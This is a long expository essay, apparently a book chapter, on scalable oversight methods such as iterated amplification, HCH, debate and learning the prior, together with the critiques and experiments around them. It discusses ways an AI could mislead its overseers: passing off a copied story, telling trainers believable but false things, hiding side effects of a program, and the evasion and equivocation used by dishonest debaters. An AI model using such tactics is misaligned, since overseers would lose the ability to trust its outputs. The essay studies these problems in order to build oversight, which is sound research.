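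Alice may also argue in a circle. She might say that the tariff will last because the steel industry will grow, and that the industry will grow because the tariff will last. To prevent this, Christiano would tag each answer with a depth that falls by one at every step. If Alice claims at depth 3 that the tariff will last, she can rely only on a depth-2 claim that the industry will grow. That claim rests on a depth-1 claim that the tariff will last, which rests on a depth-0 claim about growth, which is settled by Judy's intuition alone. He thinks people seldom need to track depth in practice, because a listener who knows what Alice is trying to prove will see that she is assuming it.

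The chain ends with Judy's intuition, so the procedure can at best work out the logical consequences of her own beliefs and standards of evidence. If Alice, Bob and Judy all overlook retaliation, nobody disagrees about it, so the procedure never examines it. The procedure also cannot settle whether Bob is reporting his evidence honestly, so Judy has to decide that using whatever arguments she has.

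Christiano added that the process won't generally converge if slight disagreements about small claims can grow into large disagreements about the larger claims that depend on them. He expected careful probabilistic reasoners to avoid most such cases, and researchers later tried to rule them out with stable decompositions. Christiano admitted that he had little empirical evidence for any of this, and said that demonstrating the benefit would be a massive scientific project even if the method worked very well.

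### The same loop in machines

Programs that play board games provide better evidence for the loop. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, uses a neural network to immediately assign a probability to each move in a position and estimate who will win. These outputs are its intuition. A search procedure uses them to explore promising continuations many moves deep, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to give the search's move a higher probability. The improved network helps the search find even better moves, and the cycle repeats.

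Search improves AlphaGo Zero's quick judgements, much as explicit argument improves the economist's. However, AlphaGo Zero also learns from the result of every game. If the network overrates some type of position, the program will tend to lose from positions of that type, and training will lower the estimate. The economist who overlooks retaliation has no equivalent results to correct the mistake.

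Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried to keep the loop but remove the external result. Their method, *iterated amplification*, alternates two steps. In amplification, a person $H$ answers questions with help from several copies of a model $X$. The paper writes this combined system as $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. In *distillation*, $X$ learns to give the slower system's answers immediately. The improved $X$ then assists the person in the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the method *imitative amplification* when the model learns purely by imitating the combined system.

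One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A planner could learn from how such systems turn out, but each data point takes ten years to arrive. So the person asks copies of $X$ which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong, and then weighs the answers. This weighing involves value judgements as well as facts. $X$ learns to predict the final verdict, and is supposed to pick up the values along with the facts.

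The sub-answers don't have to produce the verdict efficiently. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone, $X$ can still learn from the combined system. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be easy to split into parallel parts.

After training, $X$ need not follow the steps that the person used. It may answer by rules of thumb that treat the whole problem at once. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important, because splitting an interesting problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They use decomposition to produce the training data, and the result is a trained intuition.

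They tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after $k$ shuffles. A simple program replaced the person. For 40 shuffles, it queries $X$ for where the item is after 20, then for where an item in that position goes after another 20. At first $X$ answers randomly, so the combined system can manage only two or three shuffles, by looking up single ones. Once $X$ has learned those, the combined system can manage four to seven. Three more doublings bring it to between 32 and 63.

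$X$ learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained directly on the correct answers, but it used about twice as much computation per question. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. For amplification, the decomposing program had to work through only 6,000 to 24,000 questions per task, because the experimenters trained another model to imitate the program and generate most of the data.

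At each level the combined system was slightly less accurate than $X$ was one level below, because it needed several sub-answers to be correct at once. In the shuffling task, if $X$ got an extra 1% of answers wrong at every level, it would get about 27% wrong at the fifth level, since one misplaced item normally makes everything after it wrong. Each level therefore has to be very reliable before the next one builds on it.

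The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that the loop can be stable without an external result when the decomposition is correct. No person took part, and Christiano and colleagues state that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They also didn't test a flawed decomposition. If the program had consistently combined sub-answers incorrectly, $X$ would have learned wrong answers, and nothing in the training would have corrected them.

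### When trained judgement deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined whether people can acquire reliable intuition from experience. Klein had studied fire commanders who usually considered only one plan, which turned out to be good enough. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

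Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition develops only where the environment contains reliable cues and people get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could detect life-threatening infections developing in infants before blood tests came back positive. Long-term political forecasting does not meet these conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study by Philip Tetlock, in which experienced experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus among researchers that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

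How sure a person feels is a poor guide to whether their judgement is right. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on whether the information is consistent rather than on how good it is, so weak, redundant evidence tends to produce overconfidence. The economist is in that position in her fourth round, when her judgements all agree and are all too high.

Feedback can even strengthen a false intuition. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions came true.

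The economist gets her feedback from arguments. The feedback is quick, since she can solve a model in an afternoon and see whether she guessed right, whereas a real tariff takes years to have its full effect. It is also consistent, because the same assumptions always give the same result. She can therefore become skilled at predicting what her models imply.

How much she can learn about tariffs from that skill depends on the models. Mathematics is the best case for learning from arguments. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists mathematicians, livestock judges and test pilots among the professions with genuine expertise. Much of a mathematician's feedback comes from finding out whether a proof works, which doesn't depend on anyone's hunches. A forecaster might test a guess about the next twenty years with an argument, but answer each subquestion by guessing. Her feedback then comes partly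 from the intuition she is testing, which puts her uncomfortably close to the physician's situation.

The verdicts of arguments can therefore replace feedback from outcomes only to the extent that the arguments reach something firmer than the intuition they train, such as a calculation, a measurement or a step that people with different intuitions accept. Kahneman and Klein might say that argument can't help with long-term political forecasts, because they think large-scale historical developments are too complex to predict. But Christiano claims only that the approach draws more consequences from the available data, and people who have to choose a policy need some way of doing that.

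An older psychological result supports the case for distillation. In 1970 Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to predict each clinician's judgements, then tested both the clinician and the formula on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people judge inconsistently and the formula does not. A distilled model might similarly improve on its overseer by leaving out random errors. But a formula fitted to a clinician who always overrates some symptom will overrate it too.

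### Knowledge that comes without an argument

At first, the neonatal nurses could not describe how they recognised an infection. Researchers interviewed them about particular incidents and pieced together the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses.

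An AI model may have learned just as much from data, but we have no interview to draw that knowledge out. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on the positions of the planets over a few hundred days, and it accurately predicts their positions many days ahead. Something in the network must do the job of the laws of motion, but the network outputs only positions, so if it predicted a collision, nobody could check the reasoning behind the prediction.

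Alice can at least state her view in terms of simpler subquestions, but a network like this has never learned to do so, and its answer may not have come from subquestions. The overseer's task here is to find out everything the model knows about how good its proposed action is, which Christiano calls *informed oversight*.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. An overseer $B$ wants an agent $A$ to produce an output $y$ with a high value $U(y)$, and rewards $A$ with an estimate of that value, $B(y)$. The reward gives the right incentive if the estimate is efficient relative to $A$, which roughly means that $A$ knows nothing that would let it predict where the estimate is too high. This condition can fail even if $B$ is smarter than $A$. Suppose $B$ wants an original story and $A$ copies one from an obscure book. $A$ knows the source, but $B$ would have to search a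 library to find it.

Rewarding the agent for explaining itself does not solve the problem. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers a reward that adds the overseer's rating of an action to a measure of how informative the explanation is. But a good explanation can lower the rating by more than the bonus it adds. If the copied story gets 8 points unexplained and 3 once the overseer knows the source, a bonus of 2 for the explanation gives the honest agent a total of 5, which is less than the 8 it would get without explaining.

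An overseer would be well enough informed if it had the property Christiano calls *universality*. An overseer is universal for a class of computations if it has, in effect, all the knowledge that any of them contains. If an amplified human were universal for the model being trained, the model could not use knowledge she lacks to make a bad action look good to her. Universality is a goal for amplification, and a tree of people and assistants may not achieve it.

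Christiano later described the knowledge such an overseer is most likely to miss as *inaccessible information*. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. For example, people can train a model to predict what a colleague will say next, because they soon hear what she says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check a description of her thoughts.

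If the developers reward the model for consistent and plausible descriptions, a model that honestly translates its picture of her thoughts into words would score well, but so would one that works out which description the trainers will find most believable. The honest model needs extra machinery for the translation, whereas the other only has to predict the trainers' reactions, which it may already do well. If both score equally, the developers have little control over which they get.

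Christiano expects such knowledge to matter a great deal in competition. He imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on quantities that are easy to measure. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill, and its code would become unmaintainable. He concluded that amplification and debate probably cannot solve the alignment problem on their own, because they will never draw out some of what the models have learned. At the time he still regarded iterated amplification as by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. His conclusion is still a large concession, because the knowledge he had in mind is what people would ordinarily call intuition.

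### Asking for instructions instead of reasons

Christiano's own reply to the problem is a scheme he called "learning the prior". Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. In her example, every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs is standing on snow. A network trained on these photographs may learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky", and then fail on huskies standing on grass. That rule fits the training photographs perfectly, but people would never take it seriously.

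A *prior* is how plausible a hypothesis seems before the data come in. As the Alignment Newsletter summarises Christiano's view, neural networks effectively have priors too, and these are significantly worse than people's. The scheme therefore lets the computer search for hypotheses and has people judge how plausible they are. It looks for instructions $z$, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", that maximise

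$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_i \log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z).$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible a person finds the instructions, and $P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$ is the probability a person following them would assign to the correct label $y_i$ for photograph $x_i$. Nobody could supply so many numbers, so the developer trains models to predict them, partly from people's comparisons of pairs. People then use the best instructions to label the photographs taken on grass, and a final model learns from those labels, so it doesn't have to infer what a husky on grass should look like.

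The white-pixel rule and the description of the dog fit the training data equally well, so people choose the description because they find it more plausible. This prior preference decides the outcome only when the two fit the data similarly well. Suppose people consider the description 100 times more plausible, but the white-pixel rule makes each of 1,000 correct labels 1% more probable than the description does. The rule then has an advantage in fit of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000 to 1, which outweighs the 100 to 1 prior.

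Barnes describes the scheme as a research proposal more than an algorithm. Her main worry is how to represent $z$, which has to capture everything a network could learn and still make sense to people. If $z$ is a long text document, developers have no way to improve it comparable to the many tiny numerical adjustments that improve a network. The document may also be too long for anyone to read, in which case people would need amplification or debate to use it. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at any reasonable length. Recognising dog breeds is already easier to teach with pictures, and Barnes is much less sure how one would write instructions about protein folding.

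She also considers letting $z$ be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A blind person could hardly label photographs from pixel-by-pixel descriptions, but could do so with a network that reported floppy ears, a tail or a fluffy coat. However, the notes may be wrong. If a part that detects snow had the note "husky" attached, it would fit the training photographs just as well. People would have to notice that ears and coat contribute nothing to it, and reject the note as implausible. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, more than just some details of the original idea still needed work.

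Even with a good representation, people have to judge the plausibility of many claims at once, and they are often bad at judging even simple ones. It would help to ask them only whether a small change makes $z$ more or less plausible, provided they have an opinion on the subject. In the neonatal study, the researchers took their list of cues to nurses at another hospital, who confirmed it. But a person reading pages of unfamiliar instructions about protein folding may have no idea which are reasonable, and could accept a rule as bad as the one about white pixels.

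## The case against decomposition: what is lost when reasoning is split up

A person who cannot tell good instructions about protein folding from bad ones lacks years of experience with proteins. Decomposition gives her more helpers, each with a small piece of the instructions and no more experience than she has. Critics doubt that any number of such helpers can replace one person with that experience.

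### An insight that nobody in the tree can hold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection in a written exchange with Christiano in 2018. He imagined people who work for one day each, start out knowing only arithmetic and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. The method uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly a slope changes, without writing out the full table of these values. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries.

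A beginner can partly understand a second derivative by comparing it to acceleration. Yudkowsky knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. He thought that even if one existed, people who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

Defenders can reply that the tree doesn't have to work the way a mathematician thinks, because HCH, the unlimited tree of people consulting copies of themselves, can run any algorithm, including one that searches for better training methods. Yudkowsky accepts this, but he thinks it defeats the purpose. He compares the tree to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who speaks only English produces fluent Chinese by following written rules. If the room's output is a restaurant order, the man's taste in food has no influence on it. Similarly, good people who each carry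 out one step of a program cannot object to a harmful use of Hessian-free optimisation if none of them knows what it is. A tree that works this way loses much of the reason for trusting it, which was that good people do the reasoning.

Christiano answered that he wasn't relying on good parts to make a good whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He hoped to combine people in ways that add ability without adding that kind of optimisation, and agreed that the approach fails if this is impossible. He said the dispute was about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where his and Yudkowsky's intuitions differ.

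Debate offers another reply, because judging an invention is easier than making it. An AI system could invent the training method, and anyone could check that networks now train faster by timing them. This seems a good answer to the example as Yudkowsky states it, but it is less helpful for finding out what else an invention does. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also manipulates the computer's memory so that it sends out mobile phone signals. Running the program shows that it solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else. Christiano's answer was informed oversight, which again needs an overseer who knows what the AI knows.

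### Skills that come from practice

Yudkowsky also doubts that written reasoning contains everything that makes people intelligent. He argues that someone who can reason aloud about Go but cannot learn from playing it would lack part of general intelligence, at least within any reasonable amount of thinking time. If a transcript includes the step "play a thousand games and get a feeling for good positions", an inspector can see that the step is sensible, but not whether the resulting feeling is sound.

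The people in the tree can use intuition, and they do on every leaf question. But they have only the intuitions they brought with them, and one day is too short to develop many new ones. Yudkowsky reports that Christiano limited them to a day because collecting enough training examples of people working for a month would be too hard. New intuitions would therefore have to form in the model during distillation.

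AlphaGo Zero does form such intuitions, but the results of its games correct them. Yudkowsky contrasts AlphaGo Zero with an imaginary Go network that finds somewhat better moves when it runs for longer, up to some limit. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 rounds, run it for another 200 rounds and train again. This would save time, but the moves would never become better than the first network's limit. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. His reply depends heavily on that expectation, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had much evidence about it.

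### How groups divide hard problems

In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that there was already plenty of evidence against HCH. He called it an infinite bureaucracy and suggested that anyone who had done cognitive work at a company of more than a dozen people would expect it to fail. He labelled the essay a rant and warned that it was harsher than his considered view, but its examples are worth taking seriously.

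In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner who knows what she wants draws up a contract with a lawyer who knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a much better contract than the pair. He had seen the same difference between a product designer working with a programmer and a designer who could program. Companies could make a lot of money by closing this gap, but he sees no good general method for doing so.

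An engineer who replied to the essay said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but that in his experience they have to keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. He expected a hundred people with a tenth of the time each to fail completely. At his last job he often worked on the algorithms, the laser specifications and the users' requirements at once, because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm. Someone given only the subquestion "which laser should we buy?" would be unlikely to find that solution.

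Both sides agree that some work divides well, and Wentworth gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. A hundred people can also trivially do whatever one of them can do in a month, by letting that person do it. The two sides disagree about whether a group can succeed when each person does only a small piece. Wentworth thinks alignment by decomposition would need groups to succeed this way on nearly every subproblem, because a single subproblem that people can't split could ruin the result.

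The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that a tree of copies differs from a company, because copies of one person want the same thing, while economic models of why organisations are inefficient generally assume that people have different interests. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about twenty people who mostly shared a goal. Another commenter described a shared house early in the pandemic whose residents trusted one another completely, yet spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. Eventually they let people do as they liked and pay the house a fee based on the infection risk. They needed a price because nobody could easily tell what an activity was worth to someone else. Dai answered that this overhead matters less when labour is free, as it is in the imagined tree.

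Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, whereas a developer who uses copies of one model has to work them out only once. Wentworth accepted this, but added that if the case for HCH depends on it, HCH's supporters should say so prominently and test such procedures on people.

Wentworth also expects one problem to get worse as the tree grows. Someone deep in the tree might ignore their question and send back a message that whoever asked the top question urgently needs to hear something. If the message is gripping enough, each person above will pass it on, whether or not it is true. If one answer in a million were like this, the tree of 1.1 billion people in the earlier example would produce about 1,100 such messages, and the most gripping would have the best chance of reaching the top. This could happen without anyone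 intending it. Debate should be less vulnerable, since an opponent gains by attacking a false message, but only if the judge cares more about the attack than about the message.

### Context that stays with the worker

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, looks at the same loss from the overseer's side. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), he considers an AI that proposes one step at a time and learns only from how good each step looks to a human auditor before it is carried out. By the time the auditor judges a step, the AI has built up knowledge and intuitions from the project that the auditor doesn't have.

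In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature its factory tempers steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the auditor can tell only if she understands metallurgy and a lot about the design so far. The AI is rewarded only on the basis of the audit and has no other incentive to get the aeroplane built, so she has to pick out the one useful proposal among a thousand or a million that look similarly reasonable. She could get the necessary context by redoing much of the project, but then checking would take almost as much effort as doing the work.

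This example shows a limit of the principle that judging needs less than discovering. Someone can check the factors of 8051 without any other information, but the reason for the email may be spread over months of work. A debate could help if an opposing AI knew the design and could point to one document showing that the tempering temperature doesn't matter. If the engineer's reason is instead a general sense, built from hundreds of small observations, that the bolts are the weak point, there may be no such document.

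The auditor also can't easily tell what the AI is unsure about. Byrnes imagines an AI that proposes to buy a laser safety standard for $225 on the grounds that it isn't certain how to calculate a legal limit, though it may already know. If no one can inspect the AI's knowledge directly, training can only teach it to propose purchases that look to the auditor as if they would resolve a doubt.

Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn by trial and error, somewhat like a human brain, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also worried that he had missed good counterarguments. A language model that works through written notes leaves more of its context where an auditor can read it, though she still needs time to do so.

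### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among a thousand others but usually can't say how. Polanyi considered the objection that police can help a witness put together a likeness by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. This decomposition does get some of the knowledge out. Polanyi answered that the witness can use the pictures only because she can match them to the features she remembers, and she can't say how she does that either.

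His answer is less damaging to decomposition than it first appears. The witness only has to match the features, not explain how, and answering a leaf question requires no more. The method has more trouble with anything that depends on how the features fit together, because no single choice of nose or mouth captures it.

More worryingly, asking people for reasons may make their judgement worse. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams, which experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the rest answered questions on an unrelated subject. The average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did. In a second study,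 students who analysed their reasons while choosing psychology courses made choices that matched less well with the opinions of people who had taken the courses. Wilson and Schooler argued that people write down whatever reasons are easy to put into words, then change their preferences to fit.

The jam study was small, and a student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't obviously wrong. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons also made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements. But it made them better at estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon.

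A related effect has held up in a much larger test. Alogna and colleagues (2014) coordinated dozens of laboratories in repeating an experiment in which people watch a video of a robbery and later try to pick the robber out of a line-up. People who described him in writing shortly before the line-up identified him about 16 percentage points less often than those who did not. The difference was only about 4 points when they wrote the description straight after the video and saw the line-up twenty minutes later.

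Putting knowledge into words can therefore damage it, particularly when the knowledge is a matter of taste or recognition. The harm is much less likely for questions that people would answer by calculating anyway. Deciding which research project is worth pursuing probably involves both taste and calculation, so an overseer might do well to record her overall impression before breaking the question down.

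### Passing a problem on every ten minutes

Christiano had wanted experiments, and Ought ran some. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes one from autumn 2018, in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on Project Euler problems, which require both mathematical insight and code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before a new player took over. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

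The players started 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem for nearly seven hours in total. They failed at least partly because of a mistake in a single line of code, which no player found in their ten minutes. Another chain's answer was off by one part in a hundred million and counted as unsolved. One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read them. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

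Wentworth treats the experiment as strong confirmation of his view. A participant told him that progress mostly didn't accumulate, and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans are more cautious, and give an example of players quickly building on each other's work to reach a correct answer. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Many of the problems would have taken one person at least that long, so many of the chains stopped too early to show whether the method could have worked.

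Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players on problems of this kind. They made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and players who practised together might have developed better ways of dividing the work. Goldhaber later commented that he didn't think the result was much evidence on the larger scientific question. The set-up also differed from a tree, because players worked one after another and inherited everything their predecessors had written. Before any games, Shah had predicted that one of the harder problems would be nearly impossible with ten minutes per player, and said he would have been considerably more optimistic about thirty. The experiment does fit what the engineer said about teams, since adding more turns does little good when understanding the problem takes most of each turn.

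### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's later study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), split up only the judging and left finding the arguments to people who knew the material, which is closer to what debate requires. The study used film reviews by Roger Ebert. A participant acting as the expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations intended to undermine each step.

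The judges never saw the review. One judge might estimate how likely a single subclaim was to be true, given its quotations. Another might estimate how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged every step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. The analysis covers 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

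Judges who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims. Judges who also saw arguments did better. With the full trees of about four steps each, Ought could choose a rule for combining judgements that accepted ten true claims and one false one. With simpler arguments that supported the claim directly with quotations, the best rule accepted nine true claims and two false ones. The results don't show whether the extra level in the trees made a difference.

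Ought chose these rules after seeing the data, so they show the method at its best. The rule for the full trees used nearly the lowest estimate anyone gave for each step and rejected the claim if that estimate fell below 23%. Under a more natural rule, which required about three quarters of the judges to think each step was more likely true than false, accuracy fell to just under 60%, and only about 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, giving average estimates above 50% even to most false claims.

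Splitting up the judgement clearly contributed to some of the errors. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers to anyone who hasn't read the rest. In the review it is clear that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence is scattered. Ought describes the general pattern in terms of probabilities. For a false claim $S$, a quotation $q$ and the whole text $t$,

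$$P(S\mid q)>0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S\mid q,t)<0.1.$$

The opposing expert would need a quotation of about 200 characters that has the same effect as a review of perhaps 5,000, and often there isn't one.

The method also rejected true claims. One review described how a decent woman suffers one small cruelty after another until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but the reviewer never says so in any one sentence, so an expert who has to support "the reviewer liked it" with short quotations has little to quote. Under the more natural rule, the method rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Ought attributes six of those rejections partly to ambiguous or indirect evidence. Mistakes by the experts contributed to eight.

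As in Zhang and colleagues' method, every extra check is another chance to reject a true claim. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the others, they will accept a true claim with four steps about 66% of the time, but one with twenty steps only about 12% of the time. Deeper trees might make the individual steps easier, as Ought hoped, but the steps would have to become much easier to make up for the extra checks.

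Some of the failures came from the rules of the experiment. In one case, the main claim was that a reviewer was pleased about the *political* message of a film banned in China, but the subclaims showed only that he was pleased the film was spreading abroad. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which left no way to point out the missing evidence. In a debate, the opponent could have done so in a sentence. Ought proposed allowing such replies but hadn't tested them. It also reported no results for judges who saw a whole two-level tree at once, so we can't tell from the study how much accuracy was lost by splitting up the reasoning. Any judge could have read the whole review in a few minutes, so the study involved no real gap in ability, and its failures occurred on an easy case.

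### Decomposition with language models

Ought then moved from human participants to language models. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun still describe the central problem as reducing long tasks to short ones that are meaningful on their own. For example, they split the question of whether a treatment works into smaller ones, such as whether a study was a randomised trial and how high its risk of bias is.

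Reppert and colleagues (2023), also at Ought, built such systems in *Iterated Decomposition*. A developer looked for the steps where a system went wrong and split those steps further. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a medical trial rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy at assessing whether participants had followed the treatment rose from 53% to 70%. These are large gains on real documents, but people who could recognise a wrong answer designed the splits for each task by hand. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a tree can find good subquestions in an unfamiliar field.

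Wu and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. About 5% of the results matched the quality of summaries written by people. Many of the others read like lists of events. Sceptics of decomposition would expect this, because the model summarises early chapters without information about which details will matter at the end.

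In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic compared splitting a question into subquestions with reasoning through it in one continuous text. In the split version, separate copies of the model answered the subquestions without seeing the original question. Splitting kept only some of the accuracy gain from continuous reasoning, but the written steps were a better guide to what had determined the answer. An overseer might accept the lower accuracy because she needs to rely on the steps she reads.

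None of these three studies repeats the relay or the film-review experiment. They remove one obstacle in the relay, since a language model can read ten pages of notes in seconds. But the problem with the film reviews remains, where a judge who saw only part of the text could not know that the rest would have changed her mind.

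## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In Ought's film-review study, the opposing expert had read the whole review but could not always find a short quotation that exposed a false claim. Debate needs an opponent who can reliably locate the error, like Bob in the prime-counting game, who knows at every split which half of Alice's count is wrong. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing whether honest debaters can do this, using people in place of AI systems.

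### Physics debates before judges who knew little physics

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe the set-up. Two people who understood a physics question argued about it before a judge who did not. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and was free to mislead. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because the ice cube displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

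The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages, and workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts, usually as fast as they could. The debates still didn't work reliably when the team brought in very capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate and could talk to the debaters.

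One reason was that dishonest debaters could avoid committing to an answer. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. Instead of answering, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Dishonest debaters also did well when they could choose how to approach the problem, because they could pick a wrong approach and then make a series of true statements that led to the wrong answer.

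A cleverer judge would not solve this. As Barnes explained to Filan, if two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't understand the problem can only guess which accusation to look into, while the physicists know which one is real. The team therefore changed the rules so that the debaters' knowledge determined which claim the debate examined next. Both debaters state a few short claims at the same time and object to each other's. The next round deals with one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

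This let a dishonest debater waste time by repeatedly steering the debate back to the same question. In a later version, a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. Someone who knows of a real mistake can do this several times, because they will win the points back when they reach the mistake.

The team also closed some smaller loopholes. If every claim was true but together they suggested something false, the opponent could now challenge the step from the claims to the answer. Debaters who were unsure could state probabilities, which required a new scoring rule. Suppose the honest estimate for a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The new rule penalises confident errors so heavily that the honest estimate does better on average.

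The judges had to reason well without knowing the physics, so the team accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

### Cross-examination

The new format made another tactic more effective. In the iceberg debate, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air inside it, or just the ice. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't make the water spill over. The water would spill over if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true, and a judge looking at only that step would not notice the switch.

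Barnes considered having debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there would have been too many. Chelsea Voss suggested the rule that the team adopted, called *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it answers consistently, the opponent attacks whichever step that answer makes false. If it gives different answers when asked several times, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

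Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a debate about primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10: three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four, because the debater has counted 5 twice. The opponent asks the saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the two ranges overlap and their counts can't simply be added. If it doesn't, the second range contains only one prime, 7.

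The team couldn't save a copy of a human debater, so it needed substitutes. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the point where the ambiguous term first appeared and continue from there. Another version, which the team had not yet tested when it published the rules, used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. AI models can be copied, so cross-examining them needs no such workaround. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate to problems beyond PSPACE, again assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

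### One false step among a thousand

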